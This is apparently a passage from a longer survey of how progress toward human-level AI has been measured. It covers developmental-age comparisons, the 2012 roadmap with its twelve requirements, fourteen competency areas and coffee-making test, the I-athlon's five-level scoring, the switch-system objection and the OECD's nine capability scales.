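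His worry about contests is reasonable, given the history of the Loebner prize, but his remedy relies on judges' impressions, which were also a weak point of Turing's test. Two informed people could watch the same robot for a month and disagree about whether it has the manual dexterity of a six-year-old. They could at least check whether it can pick up forty household objects that six-year-olds can, and the tester could change the objects each time.

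Brooks has also published dated predictions about technology, which he reviews every New Year's Day. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) acknowledged developments he had missed eight years earlier and included new predictions about humanoid robots and language models. Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he dropped his long tables of dated predictions, explaining that few dates were left to check and that many things had gone in different directions than everyone had expected.

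Brooks remained pessimistic about hands, arguing in a 2025 post that today's humanoid robots would not learn to be dexterous despite the hundreds of millions of dollars, and perhaps billions, going into them. Hiltzik (2026), in *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*, quoted him as writing that making a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog is "so much harder than most people imagine".

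### Machines that learn in a different order

"Two-year-old level" is a useful description of a child because children gain abilities in a fairly regular order. A paediatrician who hears that a child speaks in three-word sentences can guess that the child also walks and recognises a cup, but the same guess about a machine may be badly wrong.

Progress toward Brooks's four goals was uneven in 2025 and 2026. No four-year-old could match GPT-5's success in Jones and Bergen's typed conversations, though these only partly covered Brooks's language goal because typing leaves out the tone of voice and gaze he described. Robots' manual skills were much further behind. In late 2025, 1X Technologies was offering a household robot for $20,000, with delivery the following year. The robot could do so little on its own that employees would sometimes control it remotely, partly to teach it new tasks. A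 single developmental age for AI would have to average adult-level conversation with manual skills not yet sufficient for a six-year-old's chores.

A machine can also pass a child's test in a way no child does. Infants cannot answer questions, but they look longer at events that seem impossible, so researchers measure how long they look. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) turned experiments from developmental psychology into text for LaMDA, a Google language model. In one, a car drives behind a curtain and the model has to say whether the car still exists. A model that can read the question already has language that the infants in such experiments lack, and it may have read the answer in its training data. Its reply is therefore weak evidence of whether it would keep track of a real car.

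Another DARPA programme, Machine Common Sense, stayed closer to the original experiments. It began in the late 2010s, and one branch aimed to build AI with the common sense of infants and toddlers. *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* (Moore, Oakes and colleagues, 2022) describes tests in which an AI watches short videos and signals whether each is plausible. In one test, an object passes behind two screens. In the implausible version, it never appears in the gap between them, as though it had jumped from one screen to the other.

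Moore's group varied how the object moved (in a straight line across the view, towards or away from the viewer, or in an arc), whether it was familiar or new, and whether the scene contained screens. The group could see what caused a failure by comparing scenes that differed in only one respect. On plausible scenes, the AI systems did better when nothing hid the object, and they generally did better with straight paths than with thrown objects. All of them were more likely to call a plausible scene implausible than to call an implausible scene plausible. Infants are sensitive to most of these regularities by twelve months.

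Those systems came from teams in the programme, so the results do not show how today's models would do. The method is still useful because it uses what psychologists know about children without assigning the machine an age. For example, adults notice an object that appears from nowhere more readily than one that vanishes, while infants do the opposite. A tester can look for either pattern in a machine's errors. Mueller would call this a test of resemblance, and a machine that detected every violation could still fail it.

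An age can still describe a single ability, as long as testers measure children of that age on the same tasks. Brooks's goals come close to this, because they use a different age for each ability. The age is much less useful for predicting what the machine will be able to do next. A two-year-old who cannot fold a shirt will probably learn to within a few years, from ordinary life and some help from parents, whereas a robot with the same score may need new training data or a different hand.

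## The 2012 roadmap to human-level AI: requirements, scenarios and tasks

A machine's score on one task does not show how much help it will need to learn the next. Researchers who met at the University of Michigan in October 2008 wanted evaluations to record that help. In their report on the meeting, Laird and colleagues argued that testers should measure what goes into a system, including the programming and research behind it, as well as how it behaves.

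A second workshop, held at the University of Tennessee in October 2009 to map the route to human-level AI, led to the 2012 article by Adams and colleagues. The article starts with a list of requirements and works down to individual tasks, going further in that direction than any earlier attempt.

### Measuring what goes in

Suppose two teams each build a program that schedules a hospital's operating theatres, and the programs perform equally well. One team spent two years writing rules for theatres, while the other gave its program the hospital's manual and a week of examples. If both are then asked for a school timetable, the first team has to start again and the second needs another week. Laird and colleagues wanted tests to record the extra knowledge, training or re-engineering that a new task requires. Testers can do this by setting a level of performance in advance and recording how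 much work each system needs to reach it.

The 2012 roadmap warned that scoring behaviour alone could push researchers toward engineering optimisations. It still recommended that testers record speed, solution quality and how performance changes as problems grow. But most claims about human-level systems concern broader properties, such as how well a system copes with missing knowledge, how easily someone can teach it, and whether it can take on a new task without help from a programmer who knows its internals. The roadmap treated generality as the most important property. A system with some competence at chess should also be able to teach the game, comment on a match and play variants. The roadmap acknowledged that nobody yet had a measure of how diverse a set of tasks is, which makes generality hard to score.

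It is also difficult to tell what produced a result. A system's behaviour depends on its cognitive architecture (the fixed structure it uses for every task), the knowledge its builders put in and what it has learned since. The US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored a comparison of four architectures on a few tasks in a single domain. One lesson was that controlling for the knowledge the builders had supplied was both important and hard.

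Adams and colleagues illustrated the problem with two IBM systems. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else without substantial reprogramming. Watson beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, but adapting it to insurance or call-centre work would have required significant reprogramming and people to score the relevant data. They compared such reprogramming to operating on a person's brain for each new kind of task.

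### Eight characteristics and twelve requirements

For their list, the Knoxville group turned to Laird and Wray (2010), in *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*. Bieger and Thórisson would later derive requirements from one job. Laird and Wray began with the world that a human-level system has to live in, described it by eight characteristics, and asked what an architecture would need in order to cope. In the slightly modified version that Adams and colleagues adopted, the characteristics are:

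- the environment is complex and contains varied, interacting objects with an inner structure of their own;
- it changes by itself and is open, so the system cannot rely on a fixed catalogue of objects and events;
- useful regularities occur on several time scales, from seconds to years;
- other agents affect how well the system does;
- tasks can be complex, varied and new;
- the system's dealings with its surroundings are complex and limited;
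- its computing resources are limited;
- it exists for a long time without interruption.

A kitchen robot illustrates how a requirement follows from a characteristic. The robot's perception is limited, so it cannot see the milk behind a closed refrigerator door. If it knew only what it could currently see, it would buy more milk unnecessarily. It therefore needs beliefs that do not depend on current perception, which is one of the twelve requirements.

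Two characteristics together lead to another requirement. The kitchen changes while the robot is thinking, and the robot's computing resources are limited, so it cannot work out the best response to a pan that is about to boil over in time. Planning a dinner for twelve, on the other hand, benefits from an hour's thought. The robot has to be able to think briefly or at length, depending on the time available.

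The table gives all twelve requirements, with a household robot as the illustration. The numbering starts from zero, as in the 2012 article.

| Requirement | Illustration |
|---|---|
| 0. New tasks need no reprogramming | A robot that cooks can start on the laundry without a programmer |
| 1. A symbol system | It combines symbols such as "cup" and "attic" into statements it has never met |
| 2. Knowledge tied to a particular sense | It remembers what the hall looks like and how the kettle sounds |
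| 3. Large and varied knowledge | It knows about plumbing, manners and prices |
| 4. Knowledge at different levels of generality | This drawer sticks; drawers open outwards |
| 5. Different levels of knowledge | It manages both a familiar task and one it knows little about |
| 6. Beliefs independent of current perception | The milk is behind the closed door |
| 7. Rich, layered knowledge of how to act | "Make breakfast" divides into steps, and those into smaller steps |
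| 8. Knowledge about its own thinking | It realises that it has forgotten where the cups are |
| 9. Short and long deliberation | It catches a falling glass, and plans a party for days |
| 10. Varied and comprehensive learning | It acquires facts, skills and memories of events |
| 11. Learning step by step while at work | It adds today's lesson without going back over all earlier ones |

Laird and Wray hypothesized that each requirement was necessary for human-level intelligence, but they assumed that the list was not yet sufficient. Their derivation is most convincing for requirements that a tester can observe from outside, such as keeping track of the milk. The requirement for a symbol system, by contrast, concerns how the machine works inside. It had already divided the critics of Newell's list, and a robot that coped with all eight characteristics without one would be a reason to drop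 it.

Adams and colleagues revised requirement 0, which had called for a fixed structure for all tasks. They allowed a system to change its own structure, even dramatically, as long as the programmer did not make the changes. This turns the Michigan workshop's concern into a requirement, which a tester can check only by watching what the developers do between tasks.

The characteristics are also useful for judging tests. *Una arquitectura para la evaluación de sistemas inteligentes* (Insa Cabrera, 2010), a student project in Valencia on measuring machine intelligence, checked earlier approaches, including the Turing test, psychologists' intelligence tests and mathematical definitions of intelligence, against these characteristics and found that none satisfied them.

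### From a requirement to a score

Adams and colleagues quoted two challenges that Laird and Wray had raised. The first was to find tasks and environments that have all eight characteristics at once, so that a system cannot avoid any of the requirements. The second was that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the rest. The Knoxville group took up the first challenge and left the second to individual research teams.

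The 2012 roadmap's method has five steps. The first is to list what the system needs. The second is to choose a scenario that calls for those requirements, made up of an environment, a set of tasks and some assumptions about how the system perceives and acts there. The third is to list competency areas, which are broad groups of human abilities, so that testers don't choose only the tasks that the setting happens to make easy. The fourth is to write one or more tasks for each area that fit the scenario. The fifth is to give each task a metric, numerical where possible.

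For example, requirement 6 calls for beliefs that do not depend on what the system currently perceives. A preschool is a suitable scenario because people and objects come and go. In one task, from the competency area of modeling oneself and others, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is in the room, and moves it to a blue box after Sam leaves. When Sam returns, the agent has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. The article gives no metric for this task, but a tester could use the share of correct answers over fifty such stories with different people, objects and hiding places.

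The roadmap's requirements are loosely connected to its tasks. The twelve requirements describe an architecture, whereas the competency areas describe abilities, and Adams and colleagues did not say which areas provide evidence for which requirements. A good score on the ball task shows that the system can track another person's beliefs, but not that it could do so without a programmer having prepared it for stories about balls and boxes. Adams and colleagues wanted a performance metric for every task but did not ask testers to record the engineering behind a system's score.

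The article refers to seven scenarios but describes only six. The seventh is presumably Nilsson's employment test, which marks full human-level AI on the group's map.

- General video-game learning: the system learns to play a wide range of games, including some that its developers have never seen. It receives only picture and sound, and uses the ordinary controller.
- Preschool learning: a robot, or an agent in a virtual world, learns in a setting with building blocks, balls, conversation and acting.
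- Reading comprehension: the system works through the primary-school reading curriculum, starting with picture books, and takes the children's tests.
- Story or scene comprehension: it retells a story as a film sequence, or watches a film and describes it in words.
- School learning: it joins a real high-school class as a figure on a large screen.
- The Wozniak test: a robot makes coffee in a house it has never entered.
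- Human-level AI as Nilsson defined it.

Participants submitted the scenarios themselves before the workshop. Rohrer had warned in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* that researchers may favour benchmarks on which their own systems are likely to excel. The Knoxville group dealt with this partly by including many scenarios and partly by not ranking them as steps on a single route. Any fixed order would have suited one camp, because researchers in developmental robotics tend to begin with seeing and moving, while those who favour logic begin with language and inference.

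The group placed the scenarios on a map with two axes from developmental psychology rather than putting them in order. One axis follows Jean Piaget's stages of individual development, from an infant's reaching and grasping to an adolescent's reasoning about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from other people and from their culture's tools, such as books. Preschool is low on both axes and Nilsson's test is at the far end, while video games and stories cover much of the map because they can be simple or very hard.

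The 14 competency areas are broader than the abilities in most earlier lists:

| Area | Some of its parts |
|---|---|
| Perception | Vision, hearing, touch, smell, taste |
| Memory | Working memory, events, facts, skills |
| Attention | Visual, auditory, social |
| Social interaction | Cooperation, competition, appropriate behaviour |
| Planning | Tactical, strategic, physical, social |
| Motivation | Setting subgoals, deferring gratification, altruism |
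| Actuation | Physical skills, tool use, navigation |
| Reasoning | Induction, deduction, cause and effect |
| Communication | Speech, gestures, pictures, music |
| Learning | By imitation, reward, dialogue, reading, experiment |
| Emotion | Perceiving, expressing and controlling it |
| Modeling self and other | Self-awareness, understanding what others believe |
| Building and creation | Constructing objects, forming new concepts |
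| Quantitative skill | Counting, small sums, measuring with simple tools |

Adams and colleagues wrote that the tasks in a scenario must together cover all 14 areas to reasonably approximate a test of AGI. Some of their own scenarios would have difficulty meeting this requirement. In the school scenario, the agent receives the classroom as ready-made symbols, and hidden staff may do the seeing and listening for it, so perception and actuation go untested unless someone adds them. They acknowledged that the story comprehension scenario ignores the system's own needs, which leaves little room to test motivation. They also accepted that a switch system could exploit a long list of tasks, so they preferred a few dozen fairly broad, closely related ones.

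### One cup of coffee, task by task

The Wozniak test is named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted in an interview that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues turned the remark into a procedure. The robot rings or knocks at the front door of a typical house or apartment, explains itself, and enters once the householder invites it in. It has to find the kitchen, locate the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, and sometimes must, but nobody may help it physically. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection to the developers and no special knowledge of robots.

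The first task starts at the front door. The robot may have knocked on the wrong door, or the householder may be out or may not want to let it in, and it has to recognise each situation and respond suitably. This task falls under social interaction, and a robot that pushed past a reluctant householder would fail even if it then made excellent coffee.

Once inside, the robot has to interpret gestures. If the householder points down the corridor, it should go that way by itself. If they beckon and start walking, it should follow. This is a communication task, but it also requires vision and some understanding of what the person intends. On the way, the robot must not bump into people, walls, furniture or pets, a navigation task that falls under actuation.

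The kitchen scenario requires reasoning about physical things. A drip coffee pot still works without its lid, but a percolator does not, because it forces boiling water up a tube and against the lid. A robot that finds both pots with their lids missing should choose the drip pot. Adams and colleagues listed learning this difference as a separate task, in which the robot works it out by induction from what it has observed in several kitchens. A robot could choose the right pot only because a developer had programmed in the rule about percolators, and only the second task would reveal that.

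The article's examples include no separate tasks for some abilities the robot needs, such as remembering which cupboard the householder mentioned or keeping the order for "not too strong" in mind while it looks for a filter. A tester who wanted to cover the 14 areas would have to write these tasks, then harder ones for areas such as musical communication and altruism, which the procedure does not obviously test.

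Like the small tests in Mueller's decathlon, the separate tasks show where a robot failed. Rohrer had wanted a measure that would be meaningful for both rudimentary and advanced systems, and task scores come closer to that than a single pass-or-fail result.

The human standard is unusually concrete. Most ten-year-olds can make coffee reliably with a little experience, and Adams and colleagues estimated that after a week of demonstrations and practice in various homes, a ten-year-old could do it in the vast majority of houses. They did not measure this, but someone could test it by training thirty children and sending each to ten unfamiliar kitchens. The standard also includes the amount of training, so a robot that needs a thousand hours of demonstrations may make coffee as well as the child without meeting it.

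### What 50 percent would mean

Adams and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb for judging progress. If a system performed well on varied tasks covering 25 percent of the competency areas, in several scenarios, its makers could reasonably claim interesting progress. At 50 percent they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90 percent they could say they had almost reached human-level AI.

With 14 areas, half means seven and 90 percent means 13, so "almost there" allows exactly one missing area. That area can be any of the 14, so a system that cannot count and measure gets the same rating as one that cannot learn, although the two are in very different positions.

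The areas also differ greatly in difficulty. Quantitative skill, as the list describes it, covers only counting objects, small sums, comparing sizes and using simple measuring tools, whereas actuation includes everything people do with their hands. A chatbot's makers could plausibly claim seven areas (reasoning, communication, planning, quantitative skill, social interaction, verbal creation and modeling others), with school and reading as the scenarios. Under the rule, that would count as very substantial progress, even if the system had never handled a physical object. That may be a fair description of the progress, but the percentage doesn't show how much work remains, because the easiest areas may have come first.

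Weighting the areas by difficulty would help, but there is no agreed scale because difficulty depends on the approach. The group had declined to put the competencies in order because a task that comes early for one kind of system comes late for another. Smaller ambiguities also make the count less certain. The areas have more than seventy parts in total, and the rule leaves unclear whether a system that speaks well but cannot read a gesture has covered communication. Sympathy and empathy appear under both emotion and modeling others, so one success there may count twice.

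*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) later raised a similar objection to combining abilities into one score, since a system could look general while failing entirely at something as basic as reasoning or memory. The paper proposed requiring consistently high competence in every essential faculty. Under that standard, a system competent in thirteen of the 2012 list's areas but not the fourteenth would fail. The choice of areas would also matter more, since one badly chosen area could disqualify a capable system.

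The 2012 list of competencies is tentative and incomplete. Adams and colleagues called it intuitive, said their percentages were a qualitative assessment and not a rigorous measure, and thought it most likely that neither the competencies nor the Laird and Wray criteria were necessary or sufficient for human-level AI. The list includes smell and taste, yet a person who loses both after an illness is no less intelligent. It barely covers artistic appreciation and performance, negotiation and leadership, or complex rescue work, all of which the group named as gaps.

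### Video games, school and coffee since 2012

DeepMind came close to meeting the terms of the video-game scenario in 2015 with its deep Q-network, described in Nature. The program learned 49 Atari games from only the screen image and the score, using one method and the same settings for all of them. On 29 of the games it reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, while the program trained a new network from scratch for each game with the equivalent of 38 days of play. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, after billions of frames of play. A year later EfficientZero, by Weirui Ye and colleagues, exceeded the human level in its median score across 26 games, after only two hours of play on each.

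These programs handled the picture, the controls and eventually the practice time, but they did not meet the requirement that matters most for generality, because what they learned in one game did not help in the next. Language models have the opposite strengths. In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a long role-playing game, without the game-specific training the Atari programs had needed. But its training data probably included text about this famous game, and its harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions) supplied information read directly from the game's memory, which the 2012 scenario forbids. The first complete run took more than 800 hours, compared with a few dozen for a typical player. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, works from the screen image with a virtual keyboard and mouse, and can follow instructions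 in three-dimensional games it was not trained on. Following an instruction to chop down a tree is still a smaller achievement than working out the aim of a new game from its score.

The academic knowledge required in the school scenario is no longer an obstacle. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 1410 out of 1600 on the SAT, an exam that Anderson and Lebiere had thought far beyond the networks of 2003. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal in this contest for high-school students.

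The scenario, however, requires the agent to begin with basic concepts and learn to solve problems with the techniques in its textbook, moving from simple to advanced. A language model has already been trained on more textbooks than any pupil has read, so a high mark is weak evidence that it can learn from one. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues avoided this problem in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023). They gave models a grammar book and a word list for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. On a scale that measures overlap with a reference translation, the best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro translated into Kalamang about as well as the person did. Seth Aycock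 and colleagues then found that almost all of the benefit came from the book's example sentences and hardly any from its explanations of grammar, which a good pupil would also use.

The school scenario also included a proposal to measure how the agent's presence affects the other students' learning. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial of this kind with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with a standard GPT-4 chat interface did 48% better on the practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on a later exam taken unaided. When the same model was instructed to give hints written with teachers' help, the harm largely disappeared.

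Of the other scenarios, reading and story comprehension are closest to what language models do every day. The robot version of preschool is difficult for the same reason as the coffee test. In both, the robot has to handle objects in places it has not seen.

Companies have had robots do parts of the coffee test separately. In January 2024 Figure showed its humanoid robot putting a pod into a coffee machine and starting it, after ten hours of training on recordings of people making coffee. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence tested robots in homes that were not part of their training, where they put dishes in the sink and wiped up spills, though not always successfully. That November Physical Intelligence had a robot make espresso on a professional machine for most of a day. The robot had improved by practising the job while people stepped in to correct its mistakes.

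None of the three attempted the whole test. Figure's robot and the espresso robot worked with familiar equipment, and the cleaning robots worked in unfamiliar homes but didn't make drinks. The rules would also count the remote operators of 1X's household robot as help. A convincing attempt would use houses chosen by someone outside the company, count the cups that reached the right person, and report how many hours of demonstration and remote control the robot needed beforehand.

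## Rating each ability on five levels: the I-athlon and the OECD indicators

The 2012 roadmap called for a metric for every task, but nobody can compare a robot's collision count with a program's score on questions about a story. To address this problem, Sam Adams, the roadmap's first author, and two IBM colleagues, Guruduth Banavar and Murray Campbell, proposed the I-athlon in 2016, a set of events that would all be scored on the same five levels.

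In June 2025 the OECD published its own five-level scales for nine human abilities. The I-athlon's levels would come from automatic tests, whereas the OECD's ratings depend heavily on expert judgement.

### Seven aims and a common scale

In their 2016 article, Adams and colleagues wanted tests that would:

- reward rational behaviour instead of humanlike behaviour;
- exercise several abilities in various combinations;
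- need little human work to create and score;
- have objective scoring as far as possible;
- register partial progress;
- be hard to pass with a narrow system built for the task;
- leave little room for tricks such as the deception in Turing's game.

The I-athlon proposal listed 21 candidate events, from image understanding, translation and planning to imagination and initiative. It defined initiative as organising and leading a group of agents with different goals. The researchers compiled the list themselves and did not claim it was complete.

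The I-athlon is named after the Olympic decathlon, which an athlete can win without winning any single event. A standard formula would combine the levels a system reached across events. Adams and colleagues acknowledged that some events are better measures of intelligence than others and that researchers might find it hard to agree on how to weight them.

For the I-athlon, a computer would generate every test from a seed, a number that fixes all the generator's random choices. A new seed gives a puzzle nobody has seen, and an old seed lets researchers give another system the same puzzle. A second program would score the answers on a shared, secure platform that archived every result. This design follows the CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites ask visitors to read to prove they are not bots. Software can produce any number of these images and mark the answers, and each time a program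 learns to read them, AI has advanced. An I-athlon event would similarly keep one scenario and change the amount of information or noise from level to level.

Levels one to four would represent degrees of human proficiency. To set them, organisers would recruit large numbers of people to take the tests, probably through mobile apps. Level five would be superhuman, a score some fixed factor above level four.

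### From a seed to a score

Adams and colleagues outlined four events but did not report running any of them. One is to put shuffled video frames back in order, another is to complete a task using a body in a virtual world, and a third is to name objects in overlapping images. The fourth is a planning event with building blocks, modelled on mobile physics puzzle games. A generator varies the number, size and shape of the blocks, and can add wind or an earthquake. The goal is usually to build a structure of a certain height or shape, with extra points for using fewer blocks and fewer attempts.

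Suppose one seed produces a puzzle with twelve blocks, a side wind, and the goal of building a tower eight units tall that stands for ten seconds. A person drags the blocks on a touchscreen, while a program receives the same puzzle through a programming interface. The simulator then applies gravity and wind, and the scorer checks the tower's height and how long it stands. If a standing tower earns 100 points, minus 5 for each unnecessary block and 10 for each failed attempt, a tower built on the third try with two unnecessary blocks earns 70.

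To turn points into levels, the organisers need the scores of several thousand people on puzzles of the same difficulty. They might set level one at the score reached by three quarters of players, level two at the score reached by half, level three at the score reached by one in five and level four at the score reached by one in fifty. A program that averages 70 points over 500 new puzzles is at level three if one player in five scores at least 70. Adams and colleagues left such choices to the developers of each event, who could also tie the levels to age or expertise.

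The invented scoring rule above would make level five unreachable. If level four begins at 90 points out of 100, no program can score twice that. The developers would need a score with no upper limit, for example one based on the height of the tallest tower built from a given set of blocks.

Computing power could also distort the result. A program with its own copy of the simulator could try a million towers in private and submit only the best, which would count as a single attempt. Adams and colleagues welcomed this, because repeatable puzzles would allow "massively parallel search and simulation of the solution space". But the score would then partly measure the developers' hardware, which the designers of DARPA's challenge had tried to avoid.

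### The switch-system objection

The planners of DARPA's decathlon and the roadmap group both worried about switch systems. Their worry applies to any suite of separate events, and it amounts to an argument in three steps:

1. For any fixed set of tests, someone could build a switch system, with one narrow program per test, that passes them all.
2. A switch system lacks general intelligence.
3. Therefore, passing every test does not show that a system has general intelligence.

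The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who defends test suites has to reject a premise or accept that a perfect score proves less than it seems to.

In 2016, Adams and colleagues tried to make the switch system hard to build. They argued that an event should test a few abilities together, because a selector could pick a specialist for each ability tested alone. They also suggested using the result of one event as the input for another. If a system has to listen to a spoken description, plan the tower and explain its choice, a selector that sends the whole event to a speech program or a planning program will fail.

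But the builder can write another narrow program for the combined event. Combinations help only if there are too many to prepare for. The 21 candidate abilities make 210 pairs and 1,330 groups of three, so a switch system would be very hard to build if the organiser drew a combination at random on the day. Announcing ten fixed events in advance would not create this difficulty, however many abilities each event combined. Generating new puzzles doesn't solve the problem of narrow programs either, since a program that can only stack blocks may still solve every blocks puzzle the generator produces.

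The roadmap group (Adams and colleagues, 2012) had based their answer on learning. Many of their competency areas involve learning and generalisation, so the programs behind the selector would themselves have to learn a great deal. In one of their preschool tasks, an agent must learn to build a structure such as a pyramid of blocks faster when its teacher adds spoken instructions to demonstrations and rewards. A ready-made pyramid program would work equally fast with or without the instructions, so it would fail. The more of a system's component programs can make use of instruction, the harder it is to say that the whole system lacks general intelligence. The group did not rule out that human intelligence is something like a large switch, but they did not want to encourage researchers to build one.

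The opposing view is that only performance matters, so a switch system can have general intelligence. On this view, if a system can do everything a person can do, its internal arrangement makes no difference. A hospital that needs to plan rotas, write letters and read scans gains nothing from knowing whether one program or several did the work.

This argument is persuasive for a system that really can do everything, but a suite tests only a sample of tasks. Suppose fifty tests stand for thousands of tasks. A person who passes all fifty will probably manage a similar fifty-first, but a switch system has no program for it. So even someone who cares only about performance has a reason to find out whether a system is a switch, because that affects how it will do on untested tasks. The simplest check is to write new tests after the builders have handed the system over. The roadmap's video-game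 scenario did something similar by including games unknown to the developers.

### Nine scales for governments

The OECD drew up its AI Capability Indicators for policy makers, who need to know what AI can do but cannot be expected to interpret benchmark results. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that the project team chose to rate abilities rather than work tasks because a modern economy has tens of thousands of tasks, most of which draw on several abilities at once. Human abilities also change little over time, so the scales should stay useful as AI improves.

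The nine scales cover language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence (acting independently in the physical world). *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025) lists a tenth, consciousness, in the companion volume.

Level one on each scale describes what AI has long been able to do, such as looking up web pages, and level five describes a system that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. On the manipulation scale, a robot at level one moves cereal boxes from known positions in a warehouse. At level two it puts toy blocks in a container, at level three it sets a table, at level four it unloads a dishwasher, and at level five it helps a person get dressed.

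A core group of about 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales over five years, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. Ideally, people and machines would take the same formal tests. Where no such tests existed, the experts used competitions, studies of individual systems and their own judgement. *Overview of current AI capabilities*, published by the OECD, gives the ratings for the best systems of November 2024. The OECD described the evidence for each scale separately.

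| Scale | Rating | Systems behind the rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | Benchmarks for about half of some 40 types of language task |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, which taught itself board games | Examples of what current systems produce |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | Analysis of how systems work |
| Vision | 3 | The best computer-vision applications | Ratings of 120 applications and 32 component skills |
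| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's AIBO, a robot dog | Examples judged on seven aspects |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning and checking programs that follow explicit rules | AI benchmarks and human tests that researchers could adapt |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | Three benchmarks, with each question rated for difficulty |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in factories | 11 benchmark tasks at the lower levels |
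| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and factory automation | Research literature, workshops and interviews |

The strength of the evidence varies. The vision team sampled its 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half of these were at level two, three reached level four and none reached level five. For the component skills, the team combined its own reading of the literature with judgments from surveyed computer scientists and GPT-4o. Christian Lebiere, who had graded theories of the mind with the Newell Test, wrote the scale for knowledge, learning and memory. He again worked from the systems' design rather than test results.

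The OECD also described the standard for awarding a level in two ways. In the overview, a system must consistently and reliably show most of what the level describes, but in the chapter on method, the best AI at a given level can do all of it. The experts put language models at the bottom of level three for language even though the models made up facts, reasoned poorly and could not learn as they went along. Under the stricter wording, the models would probably have stayed at level two.

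The ratings are also old for such a fast-moving field. The experts rated language models below level three for problem solving because made-up facts left them too brittle, and they thought this was still true of the preview of o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026. In May of that year it published a follow-up paper on jobs, but the project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presented the paper without any revised ratings.

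Newer models would not necessarily be rated higher. The gold-medal results at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad came after the ratings, but level two of the problem-solving scale already covers mathematical problems stated in conventional terms. Level three requires solving problems described in everyday language, though the mathematics can be far easier. Higher levels mainly require the system to work out more of the problem for itself before it can start solving it.

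### Whether a 3 means the same on every scale

A rating of three for vision is not equivalent to a rating of three for creativity, because the experts described different kinds of things on different scales. The levels for knowledge describe how a system stores and learns information, those for metacognition describe how demanding a task is, and those for creativity describe how good and surprising the results are. The scales have no common unit, so a step on one need not be as large as a step on another.

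Replacing a missing ingredient draws on abilities that are rated at different levels on different scales. A sensible substitution in a recipe is a level-one example of creativity, and a robot working out whether it can make a cream soup for guests who cannot digest lactose is a level-one example of metacognition. A cooking robot that selects ingredients according to what is available is a level-four example of robotic intelligence. Each rating makes sense on its own scale, because thinking of oat milk is easy, while finding it in a cupboard, opening it and pouring it are hard. A reader who sees only the numbers cannot tell that they concern the same cooking task.

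The OECD noticed a similar mismatch in how its scales treat hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts. Systems overcome hallucination at level five of the knowledge scale. Critical evaluation of one's own knowledge is at level three of the metacognition scale, but critical thinking is at level five of the language scale. The OECD acknowledged that it might have to make these levels consistent.

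How the experts built the scales also pushed the ratings toward the middle. They put the steps AI had already achieved at the lower levels and the remaining ones at the upper levels, and the OECD recognised that this was why every rating came out at two or three. AI rated at three has therefore achieved more of the steps on that particular scale than AI rated at two, but the rating doesn't mean it is three fifths of the way to human-level ability.

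The ratings do not describe any single system. The level-three rating for creativity depends on AlphaZero, while the OECD considered language models typical of level two. AlphaZero meets the level-three description of surprising results, but it cannot take part in a political debate, which is another example at that level. No single machine combined AlphaZero's strategies, GPT-4o's language and a factory arm's grip. Connecting the three with a selector would produce a switch system.

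The OECD suggests that level five on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for AGI, but nine separate systems might meet it, which weakens the benchmark. The robotic intelligence scale partly addresses this problem, because its top level requires one machine to combine reasoning, social skill and movement in unfamiliar places. The benchmark would be stronger if the OECD also required a single system to reach the top level on the other eight scales.

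### What the top level stands for

Level five means human-equivalent performance on the OECD scale and superhuman performance on the I-athlon scale, so the same program can receive very different ratings. The OECD considered rule-based planning programs superhuman at well-defined problems such as logistics, but rated them at level two for problem solving because they need someone to state the problem precisely. The same programs could reach level five in an I-athlon event on logistics.

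The OECD distinguished doing what people do, but faster or more accurately, from doing what people cannot do at all. It found the first mostly at the bottom of its scales, on problems AI had solved long ago, and left the second for future extensions. The OECD's choice is more useful for judging how close AI is to a person, because a very high score on a narrow event cannot hide a missing part of the ability.

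Even so, the OECD's scales use different human standards for level five, the top level. For vision, it is ordinary human sight, and for manipulation, it is a skilled person working under time pressure. For creativity, it is a world-class creator, and one of the example tasks is writing an international bestseller that critics praise. The general population's creativity is at level four. By contrast, one level-five example for metacognition is an assistant that has to find a file with a name like "eclipse" on a computer and email it to a colleague.

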